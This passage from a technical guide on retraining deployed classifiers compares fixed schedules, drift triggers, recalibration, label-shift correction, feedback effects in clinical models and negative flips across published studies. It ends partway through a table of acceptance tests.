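With $M = 100$, $T = 30$ days and $C = 1{,}000$, the limit is about 33 days. At the bank's delay of 38 days, an update could save at most about 845, which is less than its cost. For shorter delays, the table shows the interval that minimises the average daily cost.

| Total delay (days) | Best interval (days) | Daily saving over never retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 30.5 |
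| 10 | 47 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 66 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 119 | 0.7 |
| 38 | None | None |

In this case, a longer delay calls for fewer updates, because each one has less useful life left when it arrives. A developer can use the tests on past data described earlier to find out which case is closer to reality. If models aged one and two years do equally badly on data from the same month, the loss has levelled off.

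### Sudden changes

Neither curve fits a new type of fraud that appears overnight. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a rule that suits this situation better. Once a detector signals drift, the operator retrains only if

$$\Delta \cdot H \ge \rho$$

where $\Delta$ is the accuracy that the model has lost, $H$ is the number of cases expected before the next change, and $\rho$ is the cost of an update measured in wrong predictions. The rule ignores the wait for the new model. If $L_n$ cases pass during that wait, the condition becomes $\Delta (H - L_n) \ge \rho$.

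Suppose a classifier handles 500 cases a day, has lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, and can expect another change in 60 days. An update would correct 1,500 decisions if it arrived immediately, but only 550 if it arrived 38 days later. An update that costs as much as 1,000 wrong decisions would therefore be worthwhile only without the delay.

### Measuring staleness on the cases that matter

An operator also has to decide which mistakes to count. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, a model trained on the old prices makes more mistakes overall, but retraining it would do little for these customers.

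They call the performance lost by keeping an old model its staleness cost, and estimate it for each new unlabelled input $q$ from recent labelled examples $D$:

$$\psi(q, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \text{sim}(q,x)\;\ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is 1 if the model misclassifies example $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\text{sim}(q,x)$ is close to 1 for examples that resemble $q$ and close to 0 for others. Mistakes on similar examples therefore count most. The method then subtracts the same score calculated on the model's original training data. Without that step, a shift in the customer base towards cases that had always been difficult would prompt a useless update, because a new model trained on the same kind of data would misclassify them just as often.

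The simplest version retrains when the total staleness cost of a batch passes a threshold. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis chose the threshold using earlier data and the retraining cost. They then compared each policy's total cost with that of the best sequence of decisions in hindsight. The table gives the extra cost as a percentage, averaged over a range of retraining costs. ADWIN and DDM are the error-based detectors described earlier.

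| Data | Staleness threshold | Fixed interval chosen on past data | No retraining | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8 | 64 | 17 | 286 | 157 |
| Flight delays | 6 | 5 | 141 | 86 | 100 |
| Forest types | 26 | 38 | 189 | 74 | 57 |

The comparison favours the new method because the total cost is the price of updates plus the same staleness score that the method is designed to keep low. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also report better accuracy than the detectors with fewer updates, but their averages don't support this. ADWIN's accuracy was 72%, 62% and 80% on the three datasets, compared with 68%, 60% and 66% for the staleness threshold. On flight delays, the threshold also led to more updates, 28 compared with 24. A fairer conclusion is that detectors waste money when updates are expensive, because they don't factor in the price. The experiments had no deployment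 delay.

### What the delay cost a bank

Simonetto and colleagues included the bank's delays of 10 and 28 days. They replayed the 693,587 transactions that came after their stand-in model's training data, which spanned about three and a half years. They compared no retraining, fixed schedules and 15 versions of drift detectors. The schedules ranged from an update every 5,000 transactions (about 10 days) to one every 400,000 (about two years).

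The highest MCC was 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. By the paper's conversion, this gap of 0.0038 corresponds to about 1,100 transactions. The table compares the gap with the effect of other choices.

| Change | MCC before | MCC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the model's settings once, on data in date order | 0.5678 | 0.5887 | 0.0209 |
| Training on the latest 400,000 transactions instead of 50,000 | 0.5723 | 0.5857 | 0.0134 |
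| Retraining every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 | 0.5842 | 0.5887 | 0.0045 |
| Removing both delays | 0.5871 | 0.5909 | 0.0038 |

Only the second row includes the delays. Better settings raised the score more than four times as much as retraining 20 times as often did. The bank's original settings came from a test that ignored the order of the dates. Retuning the settings at every update gave no further benefit.

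More training data helped only up to a window of 400,000 transactions, which covers about two years. Training on everything available gave a lower score of 0.5841, presumably because the oldest transactions had become misleading, though the difference is small.

Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring the delays overestimates the benefit of drift detectors by up to 39.86%. They do not define the percentage. It can't refer to the MCC itself, which differs by less than 1%, but it fits the gain in MCC over no retraining if the model without retraining scored about 0.578, where their chart's scale begins. The gain would then be 0.0133 without delays, which is 40% larger than the 0.0095 with them. On this reading, the delays removed a little over a quarter of the benefit of retraining.

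All these gains are small, and the best scores come from a search over many settings, which favours settings that did well by chance, so the ranking of the policies is uncertain. The comparison does show that the choice of policy depends on the delay, since the best detector without delays was no longer the best with them. When the researchers halved or doubled the deployment delay after tuning, only fixed schedules and two types of detector still had settings among the best in both cases. A team that expects its approval process to speed up should repeat the comparison once it has.

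### When late updates do not help

Retraining did worse on the electricity data, where the task was to predict every half hour whether the price in an Australian market would rise or fall. With the same delays of 10 and 28 days, no schedule or detector that Simonetto and colleagues tried beat the original model, trained on one year of data. When labelling took 1 day and deployment took 9, retraining helped, but only with 12 or more updates.

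Two of the other studies used the same data with different delays.

| Study | Delay in the experiment | Result compared with no retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mahadevan and Mathioudakis | None | Accuracy of 73% instead of 64% with DDM |
| Sadeghian and colleagues | About 17 days for labels | About 730 more correct predictions out of 45,312, less than 2 percentage points |
| Simonetto and colleagues | 10 days for labels and 28 for deployment | No improvement |

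The benefit of retraining shrinks with longer delays, as expected in the levelling-off case. But the studies used different types of model, and Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's first model was trained on only about nine days of data, so any update would help it more.

The levelling-off case also can't explain every result. It assumes that a newer model always makes fewer mistakes than an older one, so retraining can fail only by costing too much. But Simonetto and colleagues compared scores without subtracting any cost, and the original model still scored higher. Prices may follow conditions that last only a few weeks, in which case a model trained on conditions that have just ended could do worse than one that was never trained on them.

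### Fixed schedules against triggers

At the bank, fixed schedules were best for up to seven updates, and neither schedules nor error-based triggers had a clear advantage between seven and 22. Above 22, the triggers matched the schedules with fewer updates. The best trigger, HDDM-W, which gives recent errors more weight, beat the best fixed schedule with 32 updates instead of 136. Each update requires validation and approval, so triggers can greatly reduce this work for a bank that updates often.

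Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found a much stronger case for fixed schedules. The study ran 3,933 simulations of a simple linear classifier, each with a budget of 5, 10 or 20 updates. Some data were artificial, with 10,000 cases and a change in the correct labels halfway through. The rest came from computer networks and from the American lender LendingClub. The table gives average accuracy on the artificial data after the change, for models that stayed frozen between updates. In the recurring pattern, the old and new situations alternated every 1,000 cases.

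| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error trigger | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift trigger (ADWIN) | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule outperformed the error trigger by 9 to 16 percentage points when the change was abrupt or gradual. When the change was recurring, the error trigger did better by 4 points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

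With the shortest delay, the error trigger used its entire retraining budget on random variation before the change and had nothing left when the change came. ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual change, it used only 30% of its budget, because the error rate never rose sharply enough between one stretch of cases and the next to trigger retraining.

The error trigger probably failed partly because of where it was set. Dasari measured a normal error rate of 23.8% and set the trigger at 27%. That normal rate is close to the error rate of models that learned from every new case. Frozen models still had an error rate of about 30% after an abrupt change, even under the best policy, so the trigger would often have fired without any new change. An operator should set an error limit using the same kind of model that will be in service.

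The timing of the change also matters. The change came halfway through the data, so a fixed schedule always had about half its updates left. If it had come near the end, the schedule would have had fewer left, while a well-set trigger could still have had all of its updates.

### Updating after every case

Dasari found that the choice between these policies hardly mattered if the model also learned from every new case as soon as its label arrived. The table gives the average accuracy after the change.

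| Data | Frozen, no retraining | Frozen, fixed schedule | Updated after every case, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Network traffic | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Loans | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

With constant updating, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference that met Dasari's standard for practical importance, which required a gap of more than 2 percentage points. This held even when a fully retrained model took 2,050 cases to arrive, by which time the old model had already adapted.

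Dasari's simulation supplied every label immediately after the prediction, which is unrealistic for fraud and impossible for loans, where a default may take years. If labels arrive 10 days late, a constantly updated model is always at least 10 days behind. A linear model is also unusually easy to update one case at a time, and Dasari notes that large neural networks may behave differently.

Many operators could not use this method even if labels arrived promptly. The bank's security rules prohibit training on live data without manual checks. A constantly changing model also always differs somewhat from the version that someone tested and approved, and an attacker who can submit cases and influence their labels could train it to make mistakes.

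### Updates lost during preparation

Dasari's simulation allowed only one update in preparation at a time. With a budget of 20 updates, the fixed schedule called for one every 500 cases. At a delay of 520 cases, each update was still unfinished when the next was due, so the simulation skipped every second one and only about 10 took place. Similarly, a team that schedules an update every 30 days but needs 31 days to prepare one will start an update only every 60 days if it always waits for the next scheduled date.

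Across all budgets, the fixed schedule used 83% of its updates at this delay, the error trigger used 77% and ADWIN used 23%. Losing the remaining updates lowered the fixed schedule's accuracy by less than one percentage point under abrupt and gradual change. Under recurring change, its accuracy fell by about five points because the stale model stayed in service for half of each phase.

Under abrupt change, a longer delay raised the error trigger's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the wait for each update kept it from using its whole budget early. At that delay it did slightly better than the fixed schedule, which averaged 70.3% over all delays. For abrupt changes, this result does not support Dasari's recommendation to use fixed schedules when delays are long. It suggests that triggers need a minimum gap between updates, which an operator can set without slowing down deployment.

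Simonetto and colleagues let scheduled updates overlap, so their schedules lost no updates. Overlapping updates require a larger team, as the earlier calculation of model age showed, and allowing them may make frequent schedules look more practical than they are.

### Recalibrating instead of retraining

Recalibrating a model, which means correcting its probabilities, is usually quicker and cheaper than replacing it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares recalibration with retraining on 1,347,681 loans from 2007 to 2018. The model was trained on loans issued before 2010 and tested on each of the following nine years. Each retraining counted as 5 units of cost and each recalibration as 1.

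| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Average yearly change in AUC and calibration | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration corrected the probabilities almost as well as yearly retraining, at a fifth of the cost. It could not improve the ranking of borrowers, so AUC did not change. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates might choose recalibration, but one that only needs to reject the riskiest applicants would gain almost nothing from it.

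The triggered policy first measured how much the inputs had changed. It recalibrated the model after a moderate change if the calibration error was high, and always retrained it after a large change. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice, achieving about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining. At the stated prices, these actions cost 7 units, not the reported 12. The other 5 may be for the initial training, which Rahman and Tabassum did not count in the cost of the model without updates.

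Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that the triggered policy was the most stable from year to year, but its lead over yearly retraining was tiny and the margins of error overlapped. Stability is also a questionable goal, because their measure counts improvement as instability and would give a perfect score to a model that was equally bad every year. They chose the drift thresholds on the same nine years they used for the comparison, which a real lender could not do. They also assumed that every loan's outcome was known by the end of the year. With realistic labelling delays, both retraining and recalibration would have had to use older loans.

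### Alerting and rolling back

Sadeghian and colleagues gave the operator two further options: alerting staff and returning to the previous model. Their policy allows retraining only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the new training cases have labels, and accuracy has dropped by at least 5 percentage points. If drift is present but either of the other conditions fails, the policy alerts staff. After retraining, the new model handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them. If it does worse than the old model, the old model is restored.

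They tested this on 13 datasets, five of which contained artificial changes, with labels arriving 800 cases late. When an update counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, one of two simpler policies, a fixed schedule or retraining at every drift signal, had the highest or joint highest score on every dataset. The new, more cautious policy beat the schedule, the drift trigger and no retraining on four datasets, but only when an update counted as worse than about 40 to 240 wrong predictions, depending on the dataset. Above roughly 1,000 to 2,000 wrong predictions, no retraining was best.

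The policy also has a long total delay of its own. With $\tau$ for the labelling delay, $W$ for the number of training cases, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the labelled cases needed in the two trial stages, a full cycle takes about

$$(\tau + 0.7W) + \left(\tau + \frac{W_1}{0.2}\right) + (\tau + W_2)$$

The operator has to wait for labels three times, once before training and once in each of the two trial stages. With the study's settings, the full cycle takes 6,390 cases. Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that the policy would do badly if the next change came sooner than that. On four datasets where changes came sooner, the policy did worse than the drift trigger on three and about the same on the fourth. On three datasets with enough time between changes, it did better on two, and on the third it did better once an update was counted as worse than 64 wrong predictions. One of the successes reversed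 with a different type of classifier, so the evidence that the policy needs a full cycle between changes is suggestive at best.

Rolling back helped less than its designers hoped. They expected it to help most when corrupted inputs resemble a real change and the operator retrains on them by mistake. On the dataset built to test this, the policy did roll back, but it still made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions than the simple drift trigger, which made about 327,000. Removing the trial stages, and with them all rollbacks, raised the score on 11 of the 13 datasets at the lowest update costs. The trials had rejected many new models that would have been improvements.

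These scores weight every mistake equally. If a single bad update could be dangerous, an operator may still want a trial stage and accept a lower average score. The policy also avoided many unnecessary updates. On one dataset with an abrupt artificial change, it retrained twice before the change, while the drift trigger did so 17 times. On most such datasets, however, updating less often lowered its accuracy.

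### Why the studies disagree

Three of the studies used LendingClub loans but reached different conclusions about the value of retraining. In Dasari's experiments, a model retrained on a fixed schedule reached 70% accuracy, compared with 49% for a model that was never retrained. Rahman and Tabassum found a moderate gain in AUC, from 0.608 to 0.661. Simonetto and colleagues found that retraining every 20,000 loans instead of every 400,000 raised MCC only from 0.271 to 0.274, even without delays.

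The studies differ in the changes their models faced as well as in their measures. Dasari added artificial changes to the real ones, which explains how a frozen model could do worse than guessing. Rahman and Tabassum started with a model trained only on the lender's first two and a half years of data, so an update added more data, not just newer data. Simonetto and colleagues left the changes in the data as they were.

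The choice of datasets also matters. Dasari considered five real datasets and kept the two on which a change clearly harmed a fixed model, so never retraining was bound to look bad. One rejected dataset contained 590,000 card transactions, and 190 of its 428 features had shifted, but performance did not consistently fall. Sadeghian and colleagues deliberately included a dataset of poker hands in which nothing changes, and the fixed schedule made 379 useless updates on it.

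The studies also limit updates differently. Dasari fixes the number of updates, so each false alarm leaves one fewer for later changes. Sadeghian and colleagues apply a penalty to each update, so a false alarm matters little when the penalty is small. A team with six approval slots a year is closer to Dasari's situation and should be more reluctant to rely on a sensitive trigger.

An operator can compare all four policies, including no retraining, by replaying its own past data under each one with the system's real delays and limit on updates. If the policies perform about equally well, a fixed schedule is the safer choice because staff can plan for it and it needs no threshold. It may also be worth keeping one or two updates in reserve for a confirmed sudden change. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with triggers in future work, but none of these studies tested that.

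## Retraining the classifier and testing the replacement

Under all the policies compared above, the operator responds to a fall in performance with a new model. A smaller correction is often enough, and it can be deployed sooner and risks introducing fewer new mistakes. The operator should therefore find out what has changed before deciding what to replace.

### Finding the cause

Suppose a laboratory starts to report blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 90 becomes 5, and a diabetes classifier trained on the old unit misinterprets every patient's reading. The laboratory or the operator has to repair the data feed. Retraining on a mixture of both units would teach the new model a pattern that exists only because of the fault, and the model would fail again once somebody fixed the feed.

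As a quick check, the operator can run a few hundred stored inputs from before the decline through the current system. The model has not changed, so the scores should match those in the log. If they differ, something in the processing has changed. This check doesn't cover the sensor or the laboratory, so the operator should also compare each source's units, ranges and share of missing values before and after the decline.

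Labels can be faulty too. Fernández-Narro and colleagues simulated 96,000 records of pregnant women from 2021 to 2024, with many wrong or late diagnosis codes for gestational diabetes in the first two years. Models trained on those years did badly on later records. On a chart this looks like concept drift, although the disease had not changed. Many women listed as diabetic in the early records had low fasting glucose, which indicated that the problem was in the codes and that the remedy was to correct them.

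Some changes in record-keeping are permanent and involve no error that could be fixed. In 2016 new international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, and according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Old patient records are useful for training after such a change only if somebody relabels them. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a sepsis model that uses a doctor's order for a lactate test as a warning sign. If the hospital starts ordering the test more often, the sign loses its value even though every record is accurate. The developer then has to retrain the model, preferably without that input.

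The table matches common findings to the smallest correction likely to work.

| Finding | Correction | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs arrive damaged or in the wrong unit | Repair the feed | None |
| The model ranks cases well but raises too many or too few alarms | Change the threshold | Few or none |
| One class has become rarer or more common, but each class looks the same | Correct for class frequency | None, if the new frequency can be estimated |
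| The ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate | A modest recent sample |
| New variants have appeared beside the old ones | Incremental update | Examples of the new variants |
| The ranking has become worse across many kinds of case | Full retraining | A large recent sample |

Before fully retraining the classifier, the developer can train a rough trial model on recent data and compare it with the old model on the same later cases. If the trial model is no better, the task itself may have become harder, and retraining probably won't help much.

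### Correcting for class frequency

When only the frequency of the classes has changed, a formula can correct the scores. Let $p$ be the model's probability that a case is positive, $\pi$ the share of positive cases for which that probability was right, and $\pi'$ the share now. The corrected probability $p'$ follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

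By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive given its input are the overall odds of a positive case multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the input is of positive cases than of negative ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that this ratio stays the same under label shift, so correcting for the shift only requires replacing the old overall odds with the new ones.

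Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.50 probability of being ill when 10% of patients are ill, and that share then falls to 2%. The odds of illness among all patients fall from 0.111 to 0.0204, so the new odds are 0.184 times the old ones. The patient's odds were 1, so they become 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184/1.184, or about 0.16.

The correction does not change the order of the cases. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, with two classes, it has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold. An operator who flags patients with a probability above 0.50 could leave the scores uncorrected and raise the threshold to 0.845.

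The formula is correct only if the inputs within each class have not changed. If illness fell from 10% to 2% because the mild cases disappeared, the remaining ill patients look sicker than before. The formula then overestimates the chance that a patient with doubtful symptoms is ill.

The operator also needs to know the new frequency, which may be hard to find if labels are late. One method uses the share of cases that the model flags. If recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%, and the model now flags 6.5% of cases, then

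$$\pi' = \frac{0.065 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

When positive cases are rare, this estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If that rate had risen unnoticed to 6%, the true share would be only 0.7%. Another method starts with the old frequency, corrects every score, uses the average of the corrected scores as the new frequency, and repeats until the result stops changing. This method relies on a well-calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026).

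The value of $\pi$ also needs care because developers often train on extra examples of a rare class, and the scores then reflect the training mixture rather than the class's frequency in the field. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) adds that the class frequencies implied by a model's predictions can differ from those in its training data, and proposes estimating the implied frequencies from the predictions.

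### Recalibration and incremental updates

If the probabilities are wrong for some other reason, the developer can fit a correction to recent labelled cases. A common form is

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive $a$ raises all the probabilities, a negative $a$ lowers them, and a $b$ below 1 pulls extreme ones towards the middle. The class-frequency correction is the special case with $b = 1$, and in the example above $a$ is −1.69. Some models need both numbers. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) both shifted and rescaled the probabilities, because they were miscalibrated even without label shift.

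When the ranking itself has become worse, the model has to learn from new examples. An incremental update continues training the existing model on the new examples, whereas full retraining uses both old and new ones. Incremental updates are attractive when data arrive in huge amounts. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. But a model that trains only on new data can lose its ability to recognise older cases, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

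When Ghiani and colleagues taught a classifier to name 100 malware families, ten at a time, forgetting was severe. With one incremental method, accuracy on families learned earlier fell by as much as 62 percentage points. Forgetting was much milder when the classifier only had to separate malicious apps from benign ones. For this task, they updated a small neural network every three months on apps from 2014 to 2018. Its F1 on past and current apps averaged 93.9% when each update used all the data so far and 88.8% when it used only the newest three months.

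### Choosing the training data

Old data helped much less on current and future apps, where the same two networks had F1 scores of 75.8% and 75.1%. The main reason to keep old examples is therefore to keep recognising old threats, which attackers still reuse and modify. At the bank described earlier, training on about two years of transactions worked better than training on a much shorter period or on the whole record.

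Rare but dangerous cases need separate treatment, because a rule that keeps only the last two years of data would eventually delete them. A navy might record a certain type of mine once in ten years. The developer can keep such examples in a permanent collection and add them to every training set, with extra weight if necessary. Even a small collection can help. When Ghiani and colleagues enlarged a store of old apps to as many as 1,000, the number of apps that the classifier got right before an update but wrong after it fell by nearly half. Each permanent example also needs a review date, because its label may become wrong.

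The team must also decide which new cases to label first. If analysts can label 80 a day, they might choose 50 that are near the threshold or unlike anything in the training data, since such cases usually improve a model the most. The other 30 should be a random sample. Without it, the analysts would never see new threats that the model confidently classifies as harmless, and they would have no unbiased data for testing the replacement. The team must keep some of the random cases out of the training set for this testing.

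### How a model's use distorts its next training set

A classifier that works well can spoil the data for its replacement. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* gives the example of a doctor who recognises that a patient is at high risk of kidney injury and prevents the injury with extra fluids. The record then shows a high-risk patient without kidney injury, and ordinary validation can't detect the problem.

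Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with certain symptoms would develop kidney injury without treatment. A classifier warns about all 100, and treatment prevents half of the injuries. A new model trained on these records estimates the risk at 30%. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 40%, the warnings stop and the number of injuries returns to 60. The risk in the next set of records would then be 60% again, so the warnings could switch on and off from one update to the next.

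Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers varied how often doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked, while keeping each model's recall at 90%.

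| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model of death once, after doctors had used it | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Building a model of death after doctors had started to use a model of kidney injury | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Using both models at once | Each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model leaves unflagged. If it drops from 80% to 60%, false alarms double from 20 to 40 per 100 negative cases. The study covers only simulated use of simple yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. Vaid and colleagues note that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much the treatment will help. The wide ranges reflect this uncertainty, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts for a particular hospital. The second scenario is easy to overlook because the team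 that builds the new model may not know about the old one.

Acting on a warning can also make the prediction come true. If a high predicted chance of death leads a team to limit treatment, more of these patients may die, and the records will seem to confirm the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-fulfilling feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates repeated retraining under such feedback. Each recommendation raised or lowered the chance of a click by 20%, and a model that began without bias came to misjudge users' real interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

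The same effect distorts monitoring. If a model correctly warns about 100 patients and treatment prevents the event in 60 of them, its measured precision is 40%, and a hospital might then retrain a model that was working. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how real decline becomes harder to tell from successful treatment once staff also start giving the treatment for reasons other than the alert.

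Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Recording use.** Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that hospitals track everybody affected by a prediction. The record should show the score, whether staff saw it and what they did. Simply leaving out the patients who received a warning would remove most of the high-risk cases from the training data.
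- **A hold-out group.** The hospital gives no scores for a random share of patients, so their records show the risk without the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires data of this kind. The cost falls on the patients in the group. With the numbers above, a group with 50 high-risk patients would suffer about 15 injuries that warnings could have prevented.
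- **Modelling the treatment.** A model can estimate the risk with and without treatment, but ordinary records are misleading about the difference. Patients on blood-pressure drugs often have worse outcomes because doctors give the drugs to people at high risk. Developers can fix the drug's effect at a value from causal research, which makes the predictions less accurate. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes an ordinary model for a patient's first visit and a separate part for later changes in treatment.

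None of these methods removes the problem easily, and Vaid and colleagues doubt that any single way of updating works everywhere. Recording when the classifier is used takes the least effort, but the hospital has to do it at the time. A bank can create a small hold-out group at limited cost by letting through a random sample of low-value payments that it would normally refuse.

### Negative flips

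A new model can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call such a case a negative flip, and a case that only the new model gets right a positive flip. The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, so two replacements with the same gain can have very different numbers of negative flips. In the following invented example, a replacement is tested on 10,000 cases, 200 of them safety-critical.

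| | All cases | Safety-critical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 200 |
| Old model correct | 9,300 (93%) | 180 (90%) |
| Negative flips | 160 | 26 |
| Positive flips | 360 | 8 |
| New model correct | 9,500 (95%) | 162 (81%) |

Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but the number of missed critical cases almost doubles, from 20 to 38. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because a split as uneven as 26 to 8 would occur about 0.3% of the time if negative and positive flips were equally likely among the critical cases.

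Adding a class is a common cause of negative flips, in which the updated model misclassifies something the old model got right. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain that each new class takes up room between the existing ones, so small shifts in the boundaries can change old decisions. In one of their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the updated model's error rate on the original classes fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but it still misclassified 6.1% of the photographs in those classes that the old model had got right. A navy that adds a new type of mine to its classifier should expect some flips among the old types.

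Ghiani and colleagues measured negative flips among malicious apps. They also tested a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. With it, training minimises

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i (\alpha + \beta c_i)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x_i) - f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training loss, $f$ and $f_{\text{old}}$ give the class scores of the new and old models, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model classified example $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The numbers $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ gives extra protection to decisions that were right. The table shows averages in per cent on past and current apps from two datasets.

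| Data used for each update | Recall, 2017–2019 | Negative flips, 2017–2019 | Recall, 2014–2018 | Negative flips, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 87.1 | 1.2 | 92.3 | 0.5 |
| Newest three months | 84.0 | 3.2 | 84.9 | 2.9 |
| Newest three months, with penalty | 83.7 | 1.1 | 81.3 | 1.8 |

On the 2017–2019 apps, the penalty removed two thirds of the negative flips and hardly affected recall. On the 2014–2018 apps, it prevented negative flips in 1.1% of the malware but lowered recall by 3.6 points, so the network missed more malware overall. A low rate of negative flips is therefore a poor goal by itself, since even a model that never changed would have none. Retraining on all the data was best or nearly best on every measure, so the penalty is mainly useful to teams that can't do full retraining or no longer have the old data.

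Another option is to keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new model's in each case, an approach that *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions among earlier work. This requires a reliable rule for choosing, which is hard to find. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six language model updates and found that no single signal, such as the old model's confidence, best predicted negative flips in every task. Negative flips may be easier to predict in classifiers, but for now the dependable way to find them is to run both versions on the same labelled cases and compare the answers.

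### Robustness lost in an update

Negative flips also affect protection against attacks. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested seven published image classifiers trained to resist attack. For each classifier and each of 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would cause a mistake. They then counted the photographs on which the attack failed against an old model but succeeded against its replacement.

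Even when the replacement was more robust on average, this happened on roughly 2% to 6% of the photographs. In one case, error under attack fell from 41.6% to 40.7%, but 6.3% of the photographs lost their protection. All the attacks were of one type, so the study doesn't test whether an update can make a model weaker against one type of attack and stronger against another. The fine-tuning experiments by Dai and colleagues, described earlier, show that this can happen too.

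The team's remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the more robust replacement and trains it further on attacked photographs. The training objective rewards three things:

1. Classifying the attacked photograph correctly.
2. Staying close to the replacement's original scores.
3. Staying close to the old model's scores wherever the old model withstands the attack.

Angioni and colleagues compared this with the penalty described above, both with and without attacked photographs in the training data. The table shows the average change in percentage points over ten updates, relative to simply installing the replacement. Negative numbers are improvements.

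| Method | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Negative flips | Photographs that lost protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, ordinary photographs | −4.62 | +15.14 | −1.58 | +11.05 |
| Penalty, attacked photographs | −2.59 | +4.38 | −1.12 | +2.16 |
| New method | −1.62 | +0.29 | −1.00 | −0.18 |

The new method was clearly better than the two alternatives at preserving robustness, but barely better than simply installing the replacement. On average, 4.9% of photographs lost protection with simple installation and 4.7% with the new method, a difference of about four photographs out of 2,000. In three of the ten updates, the new method did worse. It also requires 12 passes through 40,000 training photographs, with an attack on each one, and the team tried four combinations of settings per update. On this evidence, few operators should delay an update to use it.

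In one update, the ordinary penalty cut the error on unaltered photographs from 12.9% to 5.4% and the rate of negative flips from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the error under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. A team that tested only unaltered photographs would have considered this the best model and missed the loss of robustness.

### Acceptance tests and the time they take

The team uses an acceptance test to decide whether the replacement may go forward to approval and release. It should set the pass marks in advance, as with stop limits.

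| Test | What it can reveal | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Newest labelled data | Whether the new model is better under present conditions | Waiting for labels |
| Old critical cases | Negative flips on rare or dangerous cases | Very little, once the collection exists |
| Subgroups | Decline at one hospital, on one scanner or in one group of patients | Collecting enough cases in each group |
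| Known attacks | Lost robustness | Computing time and skilled testers |
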